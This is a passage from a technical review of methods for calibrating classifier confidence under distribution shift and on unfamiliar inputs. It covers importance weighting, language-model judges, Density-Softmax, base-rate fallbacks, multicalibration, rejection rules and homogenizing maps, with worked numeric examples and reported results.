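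Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the output layer with a Gaussian process, which keeps a distribution over possible output functions instead of a single fitted function. The range of plausible answers widens in directions that the training data cover poorly. The Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

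A higher single temperature involves the same kind of trade-off, but the experiments did not include one, so it is unclear whether the Gaussian process detected the clouds or lowered confidence on every input. The Gaussian process also needed more tuning than the other methods. Its first version used a kernel based on the distance between inputs, which gave unstable fits for several networks, so a linear kernel replaced it.

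Averaging five output layers helped only partly. For one network, Prithvi, ECE fell by 0.026 at the middle cloud level but rose by 0.027 at the highest. All five layers used the same features, so they probably disagreed much less than separately trained networks would.

Under corruption, the features of the satellite-pretrained networks kept more of their arrangement than those of the other networks, with an average similarity of about 0.82 against 0.61, where 1 means an identical arrangement. Their accuracy still fell about as much as the others'. A distance-based novelty score computed from such features might therefore detect less of the shift, just where overconfidence is greatest. But in about 10% of cases, an image's features had moved more than the median amount while the network was wrong at a confidence above 0.9. Distance could in principle expose those mistakes, which confidence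 alone can't.

### Weighting the calibration examples

If an engineer has unlabelled inputs from the place of use, importance weighting can make an old calibration set stand in for a new one. Each calibration example gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*)/*p*_cal(*x*),

which is how common such an input is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration set. The engineer then chooses the temperature that minimises the weighted loss, because

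average loss on new inputs = average of *w*(*x*) · loss on calibration inputs.

Suppose children make up 5% of a calibration set of 1,000 faces but half the faces the network sees in use. Each child's face gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each adult's a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. If the network is right on 90% of adults and 70% of children, and its two logits always differ by 4, weighting raises the fitted temperature from 1.91 to 2.89.

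The weights make the fit noisier because a few examples now have a large influence on it. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², measures this. Here it is 190, so a fit to the 1,000 weighted faces is about as noisy as a fit to 190 unweighted ones.

The equality holds only under two assumptions. First, the chance of each label given the input must stay the same, which fails if a new hospital applies a stricter definition of disease. Second, the calibration set must include the kinds of inputs that appear in the new data, because weighting can't correct for children if the set contains none.

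Unlabelled data can't confirm the first assumption. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with a simple case. Suppose all the new inputs look alike and the right confidence is either 0.25 or 0.75. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so any method must assign the same confidence in both, and in at least one that confidence is wrong by at least 0.25.

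In practice nobody knows the two densities. The usual approach is to train a separate classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If *c*(*x*) is its probability that *x* is new, and ρ is the share of new inputs among its training examples, the estimated weight is

*w*(*x*) = (1 − ρ)/ρ · *c*(*x*)/(1 − *c*(*x*)).

With equal shares and *c*(*x*) = 0.9, the weight is 9. The probability *c*(*x*) works like a novelty score, but it changes how much each calibration example counts and leaves the temperature the same for every input.

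### Language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab tested importance weighting on language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. Each judge stated a probability that the answer was correct. The answers came from eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension and computer code, with 40 answers in each. The main experiment calibrated each of eight judges on one domain and tested it on another, for all 448 combinations of judge and domain pair.

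The table gives the average results on the new domain. The Brier score here is the squared error of a single probability, so a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 0.250. The harm rate is the share of combinations in which calibration made the Brier score worse.

| Calibrator | Labelled data | Brier score | ECE | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
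| Platt scaling, importance-weighted | One other domain | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature | Seven other domains, pooled | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

Importance weighting changed nothing because the domains did not overlap. A classifier could tell one domain's questions from another's almost perfectly. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the rest were nearly equal, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The method did work in an artificial test with overlapping data, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did. Representing the questions differently might reveal some overlap that word counts miss.

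Fitting a temperature to 16 labels from the new domain gave the best result, even though the single-domain temperature had 24 labels. But the best Brier score, 0.243, is barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The temperatures probably helped mostly by flattening extreme and uninformative scores towards 0.5. The uncertainty ranges of the three temperature methods also overlap widely. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against Platt scaling on data from outside the new domain than for any particular source of labels.

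Platt scaling probably did worse because its offset lets it fit how often answers are right in the old domain, and that rate can be badly wrong for the new one. Temperature scaling has no offset, so it can't carry the old rate over.

Calibration fitted on another domain looked riskier for stronger judges, which had less to gain from it. For four larger models, Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised the Brier score by 0.018 on average, while fitting it on 16 answers from the new domain lowered the score by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, the first approach raised the score by 0.052 and the second lowered it by 0.052, though this result comes from a single judge.

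The difference in accuracy between the two domains did not reliably predict a bad transfer. Its correlation with the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score was only 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and it was 0.09 with answers from a second model. Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test that can prove a transferred calibrator has failed, but even with 1,024 labels per domain it caught only 13% of the failures. A team with 16 labels would do better to use them to fit a new temperature than to test the transferred calibrator.

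### When one temperature carries over

Some models hardly need different calibration data. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models that match images with text, such as CLIP, without tuning them to a task. They fitted one temperature on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on sets that included sketches and other renditions of the same objects. The average ECE after scaling was about 0.05, compared with about 0.15 for networks trained on ImageNet.

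The source of the calibration images mattered little. Fitting the temperature on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, also clearly lowered ECE on the ImageNet sketches. Using only 40 to 50 random images gave a result close to that of the full calibration set, even though so few images leave out most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the calibrator. Network size does not seem to be the reason, because pretraining helped even when the design stayed the same. Adding textures to the calibration data improved the pretrained networks' calibration further.

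Pretraining on images closer to the task does not always improve calibration. The networks pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident under cloud than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The variety of the training images may matter more than their subject. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, which probably included many sketches, so a sketch that is far from ImageNet's photographs may still be close to images in CLIP's training data.

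## What confidence is right for an input unlike anything in the training data?

No rule gives the right confidence for every input unlike the training data, because the data don't determine how often each label occurs where there are no examples. Any choice of confidence there depends on an assumption from outside the data. Lowering confidence with distance is cautious, but it makes a classifier underconfident if most of its predictions on unfamiliar inputs are correct.

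### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier only on X-rays of adults. Of the adults with a certain shadow, 80% have a disease, and the classifier learns to give them a 0.8 probability of having it. Then a child arrives with the same shadow. In world A, 90% of children with this shadow have the disease. In world B, the shadow is usually a harmless sign of growth, and only 10% of children with it have the disease.

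Adults are the same in both worlds, so the hospital's data look the same too. As in Afrin and Shihab's case with unlabelled inputs, any procedure must then give the same probability, *q*, in both worlds. Since the right value is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, *q* is wrong by at least 0.4 in at least one. More X-rays of adults wouldn't help. A novelty score might show that the child is unlike the adults, but it would also be the same in both worlds.

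Lowering the classifier's confidence from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the error in world B from 0.7 to 0.4 but raises it in world A from 0.1 to 0.4. The table gives the expected Brier score for three choices of *q*.

| *q* | World A | World B | Average, if the worlds are equally likely | Average, if world A has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.46 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
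| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A doctor should state a confidence of 0.5 if she thinks the two worlds are equally likely, or if she wants to limit the damage in the worse one. A doctor with good reason to expect children to resemble adults should stay near 0.8. We can't tell from the X-rays of adults which doctor is right.

### Equal probabilities, base rates and extrapolation

The usual argument for equal probabilities is that they guard against the worst case. With *K* labels, they give a Brier score of 1 − 1/*K* whichever label is true. Any other forecast gives some label less than 1/*K* and scores worse if that label is true. *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2024) starts from this result. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the best worst-case score uses the learned probabilities on familiar inputs and equal probabilities on all others.

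Results in practice can be far from the worst case. Li and Hoiem's network correctly identified the gender of 85.3% of unfamiliar faces. If it had stated a confidence of 0.5 for each face, it would have been underconfident by 0.35 and had a Brier score of 0.50, compared with 0.25 if it had stated 0.853. Equal probabilities also depend on the choice of labels. With the labels "cat" and "dog", this approach assigns an unfamiliar animal a 1/2 chance of being a cat. Splitting "dog" into "small dog" and "large dog" lowers that chance to 1/3 for the same animal.

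Another answer is the base rate, which is how often each label occurs in the training data. Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, derive it from Bayes' rule:

chance of label *y* given *x* = *f*ᵧ(*x*) · *P*(*y*) / (*f*₁(*x*) · *P*(1) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*) · *P*(*K*)),

where *P*(*y*) is the base rate of label *y* and *f*ᵧ(*x*) is how common inputs like *x* are among examples with that label. Far from the data, they argue, there is no evidence to favour any label, so all the *f*s should be equal. They then cancel out and leave *P*(*y*).

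But having no evidence that the *f*s differ doesn't show that they are equal. If 95% of a hospital's patients are healthy, the base rate gives a strange-looking scan a 95% chance of coming from a healthy patient, even though disease may be why it looks strange. So the base rate can be a very confident answer. It equals the worst-case answer only if all labels are equally common.

Extrapolation is a third possibility, and it can justify *raising* confidence outside the data. Suppose an engineer tests a machine part at loads from 0 to 10 and knows from physics that the log-odds of failure rise linearly with load. If the tests give log-odds of −2 + 0.4 · load, the chance of failure is 0.88 at a load of 10 and 0.94 at an untested load of 12. Barber (2020) points out in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that statistical inference is possible when we know the relationship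 belongs to a family such as straight lines. We rarely have that kind of knowledge for an image classifier.

### Models that fall back on equal probabilities

Density-Softmax multiplies the logits by a density between 0 and 1, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/density. The logits (4, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.936 at a density of 1, 0.736 at 0.5 and 0.415 at 0.1. At a density of 0, each of the three labels gets a probability of 1/3.

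Bui and Liu's method changes how the network trains, so it isn't a post-hoc correction. They first train the whole network while penalizing large changes in the features caused by small changes in the image. They then freeze the features, fit a normalizing flow to estimate their density, and retrain the last layer with the density included.

Bui and Liu prove that their method's class probabilities become equal as the distance from the training features grows without limit. This requires the density to fall faster than the logits grow, as a bell-shaped density does. DAC lacks this property because its temperature is bounded. Bui and Liu also state that their method can't increase ECE if the ordinary network is overconfident in every confidence bin. That claim needs a further condition, because the method could lower confidence too far. If a network has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 90%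 of the time, a low density could reduce its confidence to 0.6, which would widen the gap from 0.05 to 0.30.

The table gives ECE in percent. The ensembles have four networks.

| Dataset | Familiar, ordinary network | Familiar, ensemble | Familiar, Density-Softmax | Corrupted, ordinary network | Corrupted, ensemble | Corrupted, Density-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
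| CIFAR-100 | 8.6 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Density-Softmax had the lowest calibration error on corrupted images and took almost no longer per image than the ordinary network. But the density may not be the main reason for the lower error. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 76.1% to 79.2%, which could account for about a third of the drop in ECE on those images. The ordinary network also had no temperature correction, and in the tests of DAC a single temperature removed most of the calibration error on corrupted images for most networks. When Bui and Liu removed only the density, ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 1% to 3%, which suggests that the density does help. They also warn that density is hard to estimate and that their method reduces overconfidence only if unfamiliar images get a lower density.

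Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, reach a similar answer by a different route. A Bayesian neural network keeps many plausible settings of its weights and averages their predictions. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before training, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Their prior gets wider with distance:

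spread(*x*) = σ₀ + exp(φ) · *d*(*x*),

where *d*(*x*) is the feature distance from *x* to the nearest training example and φ controls how much distance matters. The distance is zero at the training examples, so training doesn't change. For a new input, the method takes the settings found in training and reweights them to match the wider prior. If the spread doubles from 1 to 2, a setting in which some weight equals 2 gains about four times as much influence as one in which it equals 0.5. Settings with large weights tend to disagree more on distant inputs, so the average moves towards equal probabilities. The reweighting can be unstable, a problem Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge.

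φ is chosen to bring the predictions as close as possible to equal probabilities on a set of inputs where the network should be uncertain. The set contains out-of-distribution inputs or, if none are available, misclassified validation images, which tend to lie far from the training data. The fit excludes correct predictions, so it doesn't penalise underconfidence on distant inputs that the network gets right.

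The image experiments measured detection, not calibration. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the rate at which handwritten digits ranked as more novel than clothing rose from 70.3% to 99.7%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the rate rose only from 90.7% to 91.0% for CIFAR-100 images, and it fell from 96.7% to 95.2% for house numbers. Detommaso and colleagues also tested numerical predictions, removing the middle of each input's range from the training data. These tests are more informative about calibration because the held-out inputs have correct answers. The wider prior helped a lot on one of the five datasets, where the original network had failed badly, and made little difference on the other four.

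### A model that falls back on base rates

Dey and colleagues build the base-rate answer into two kinds of model, kernel density forests and kernel density networks. The first starts from a decision forest, which combines many decision trees, and the second starts from a ReLU network. Decision forests and ReLU networks both divide the input space into regions.

The method discards every region without training examples and places a bell curve over the examples in each remaining region. For a new input, it finds the nearest curve, measuring nearness by how often two inputs follow the same path through the trees, or switch the same units on and off in the network. The curve's height at the new input and the mix of labels in the region give each *f*ᵧ(*x*), and the method adds a small constant to each.

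Adding that constant to each label's curve makes the predicted probabilities return to the base rates far from the data. Suppose two labels have base rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and the constant is 0.01. Close to the data, the curves might contribute 0.50 for the first label and 0.05 for the second, and Bayes' rule then gives the first label a probability of 0.95. Farther out, the contributions might fall to 0.005 and 0.0005, which lowers that probability to 0.77. Very far away, the contributions are negligible, the constants cancel, and the probability is 0.70.

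Dey and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to the base rates as the distance goes to infinity. They give no guarantee at any finite distance and explain that none could hold for every training distribution. So the theorem doesn't determine the right confidence for an unseen breed of dog, which is only moderately far from the data.

They tested the network version on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With the correction, the average gap between the model's confidence and the base rate of 0.1 fell from 0.87 to 0.01 on images of house numbers, and from 0.47 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100 images. On familiar images, accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.1% to 97.5%, and ECE stayed at or below 1%.

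However, the measure treats the base rate as the right answer, and the method is designed to approach it. None of the labels fit the test images, so nobody could compare confidence with accuracy. The results show that the method does what Dey and colleagues intended, but they don't test whether the base rate is right for unfamiliar images that one of the labels does fit.

### Unfamiliar but easy inputs

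Another of their experiments illustrates the main objection to lowering confidence on all unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small network to tell circles from rectangles, all drawn at one brightness, and then varied the brightness. The original network stayed confident, while the corrected one lost confidence as the brightness moved away from its training value. Dey and colleagues count this as a success, but brightness doesn't change a shape, and if the network still labels dimmer circles correctly, the correction has made it underconfident. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, similarly ask whether a classifier of shapes should be uncertain about a known shape in a new colour if colour is irrelevant to the task.

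Overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence, which is a good reason to act cautiously but a weaker one to misstate the probability. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, note that low-confidence medical images can go to a human expert, whereas confident mistakes may have serious consequences. A hospital that fears missed diagnoses can refer every image with a confidence below 0.95. But if the classifier assigns 0.5 to every unfamiliar image, the hospital has to refer them all, even if 85% of the predictions are right, and the expert can't tell from the scores which to look at first.

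Confidence needn't fall by the same amount on every unfamiliar input. Bui and Liu tested Density-Softmax on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of images for the CIFAR-10 labels. It was less underconfident than the ensemble and had an expected calibration error of 1.6%, compared with the ensemble's 2.5%. The shift was mild, though, since the ordinary network still labelled 89.9% of the images correctly.

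### What data can guarantee

Much stronger guarantees are possible where there are enough labelled examples. A classifier is *multicalibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, within a chosen tolerance, in every group on a list and at every level of confidence. The groups can overlap, so a list for medical images might include women, people over 60 and images with low proximity.

The basic procedure finds a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, shifts the confidence there by the gap, and repeats. It has to repeat because a correction for women may disturb the calibration for people over 60. It eventually stops because shifting a share *s* of the predictions by a gap *g* lowers the average squared error by *s* · *g*². If every correction covers at least 1% of the predictions and a gap of at least 0.05, the error falls by at least 0.000025 each time. The squared error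 of a probability is never above 1, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections.

A finite sample makes the guarantee looser. If a fixed group has 1,000 labelled examples, its measured accuracy is within about 0.04 of its true accuracy in at least 95% of samples, whatever the distribution. With 100 examples the margin is 0.14, and with 10 it is 0.43. A group with no examples has no guarantee. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) studies such guarantees for inputs divided into fixed groups and for cases where the mix of inputs changes. Reweighting for such a change again requires the old and new inputs to overlap.

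We can't keep making the groups smaller until each contains a single input, even in the middle of the training data. A second pair of worlds shows why. In one world, every input has an 80% chance of the first label. In the other, each input has a fixed label, which is the first for a random 80% of inputs and the second for the rest. If no input ever occurs twice, data from the two worlds look exactly alike. Stating 0.8 for every input is calibrated in both, because calibration is about averages. But in the second world, the true probability for each input is 0 or 1, so 0.8 is not correct for any single input.

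Barber proves that if no exact input has a positive chance of recurring, a valid confidence interval for the label probability at a given input can't in general become arbitrarily narrow, however large the sample. A simple underlying pattern doesn't allow a narrower interval unless the statistician assumes the pattern in advance. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) similarly concludes that, for numerical outcomes, estimating the median at a given input without assumptions is as hard as predicting the next value there.

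Prediction sets have the same limitation. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all inputs, but guaranteeing it for each individual input is impossible without assumptions (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*). *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that with continuous inputs, a method that guaranteed coverage for each one would have to return trivial sets. Barber and colleagues look for useful guarantees between these extremes. One such guarantee could apply to low-proximity images as a group, if the calibration set contains enough of them.

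### Declining to answer

A classifier can also avoid giving a poorly supported probability by declining to answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and sending the case to an expert has a loss of 0.2. In the example with the child, classifying the X-ray as diseased has an expected loss of 0.1 in world A and 0.9 in world B. The hospital can limit its expected loss to 0.2 by sending the X-ray to an expert, even if it doesn't know which world it is in.

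The usual method is the reject-or-classify rule. An engineer computes a novelty score for each familiar validation image and sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. The system rejects every new input that scores above the threshold and classifies the rest as if they were familiar.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz criticise this rule because it ignores how clear the prediction is. It may reject an unusual but easy image and accept a confusing one just below the threshold. It also rejects with complete certainty, whether the image is slightly or extremely unusual. Finally, the novelty score and the logits are on different scales, so the score may grow too slowly to outweigh the logits on inputs that fit none of the labels.

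Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, adds a label for "none of these", converts the novelty score into that label's logit, and applies an ordinary softmax to all the labels. With the logits (4, 1, 0), a novelty logit of −2 gives the first label a probability of 0.93. A novelty logit of 3 lowers it to 0.70 and gives "none" 0.26, and a novelty logit of 6 gives "none" 0.87. They fit the conversion from score to logit without any out-of-distribution images by relabelling the 5% most novel validation images as "none" and minimising NLL.

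The table shows ECE in percent under the reject-or-classify rule and the change, in percentage points, from switching to the unified method. The two novelty scores are the distance to the nearest neighbours and a score based on the largest logit.

| Test images | Right answer | ECE, neighbour distance | Change | ECE, largest logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | A known label | 7.3 | −0.8 | 6.2 | −0.6 |
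| Corrupted photographs | A known label | 55.0 | +1.6 | 48.0 | −0.4 |
| Artistic renditions | A known label | 54.5 | +2.9 | 56.3 | −1.0 |
| New classes similar to ImageNet's (NINCO) | None | 35.1 | −4.1 | 40.3 | −3.3 |
| Wildlife outside ImageNet's classes | None | 19.6 | −5.0 | 22.6 | −5.3 |
| Textures | None | 6.0 | −1.2 | 29.8 | −4.1 |

The unified method helped most on inputs that none of the labels fit. On corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, the changes were small and mixed, and ECE stayed close to 50%. These images have a correct label, so rejecting one counts as a confident mistake. The fitting procedure may contribute to the problem because it uses unusual photographs that have a correct label as examples of "none".

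Unlike a temperature, a "none" label takes probability from all the other labels in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. In the example above, the first label has 0.936 of the probability not assigned to "none", whatever the novelty score. The method can lower the confidence that any label applies, but it can't make the choice between "cat" and "dog" less certain for an unseen breed. A system that receives both unseen breeds and pizzas could need both a temperature and a "none" label.

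Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also point out that no novelty score can capture every way two inputs might differ. They conclude that estimating uncertainty is probably impossible without strong assumptions. Rejection therefore has the same weakness as a novelty-weighted temperature, because an unfamiliar input that looks ordinary in feature space passes the test.

### Recalibrating without hiding novelty

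Many systems use the spread of the predicted probabilities to spot novel inputs, and a calibrator fitted only on familiar data can make that harder. Qian and colleagues looked for a calibrator that is more flexible than a single temperature but avoids this side effect. They call a map of the logits *homogenizing* if it never widens the gap between any two logits. A homogenizing map that also keeps the logits in order leaves the predicted label unchanged and can't raise the confidence.

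Their map applies the same curve to every logit *z*:

*g*(*z*) = −(*c*/*a*) · ln(1 + exp(−*a*(*z* − *b*))).

The slope of the curve falls from *c* for low logits to zero for high ones. In the paper's preferred version, *c* is 1/*T*, where *T* is the fitted temperature, so each gap between logits shrinks at least as much as under temperature scaling. With *T* = 2, *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.67, compared with 0.74 under temperature scaling alone. The logits (8, 5, 4) have the same gaps but lie on a flatter part of the curve, so their confidence is only 0.39.

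Qian and colleagues fitted the map on 8,000 CIFAR-100 images for each of five networks. The map had lower ECE than temperature scaling for every network and was almost as good at detecting house numbers and pictures of classrooms. A version without the limit on the slope had similar ECE but was worse at detection. For two of the networks, this version made the predictions *less* spread out on nearly 60% of the house numbers.

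The preferred version spread out the predictions on novel images slightly more than temperature scaling did, but this didn't improve detection. Lowering confidence helps separate novel images from familiar ones only if confidence falls more on the novel ones. The map also made the networks slightly more underconfident on familiar images than temperature scaling did.
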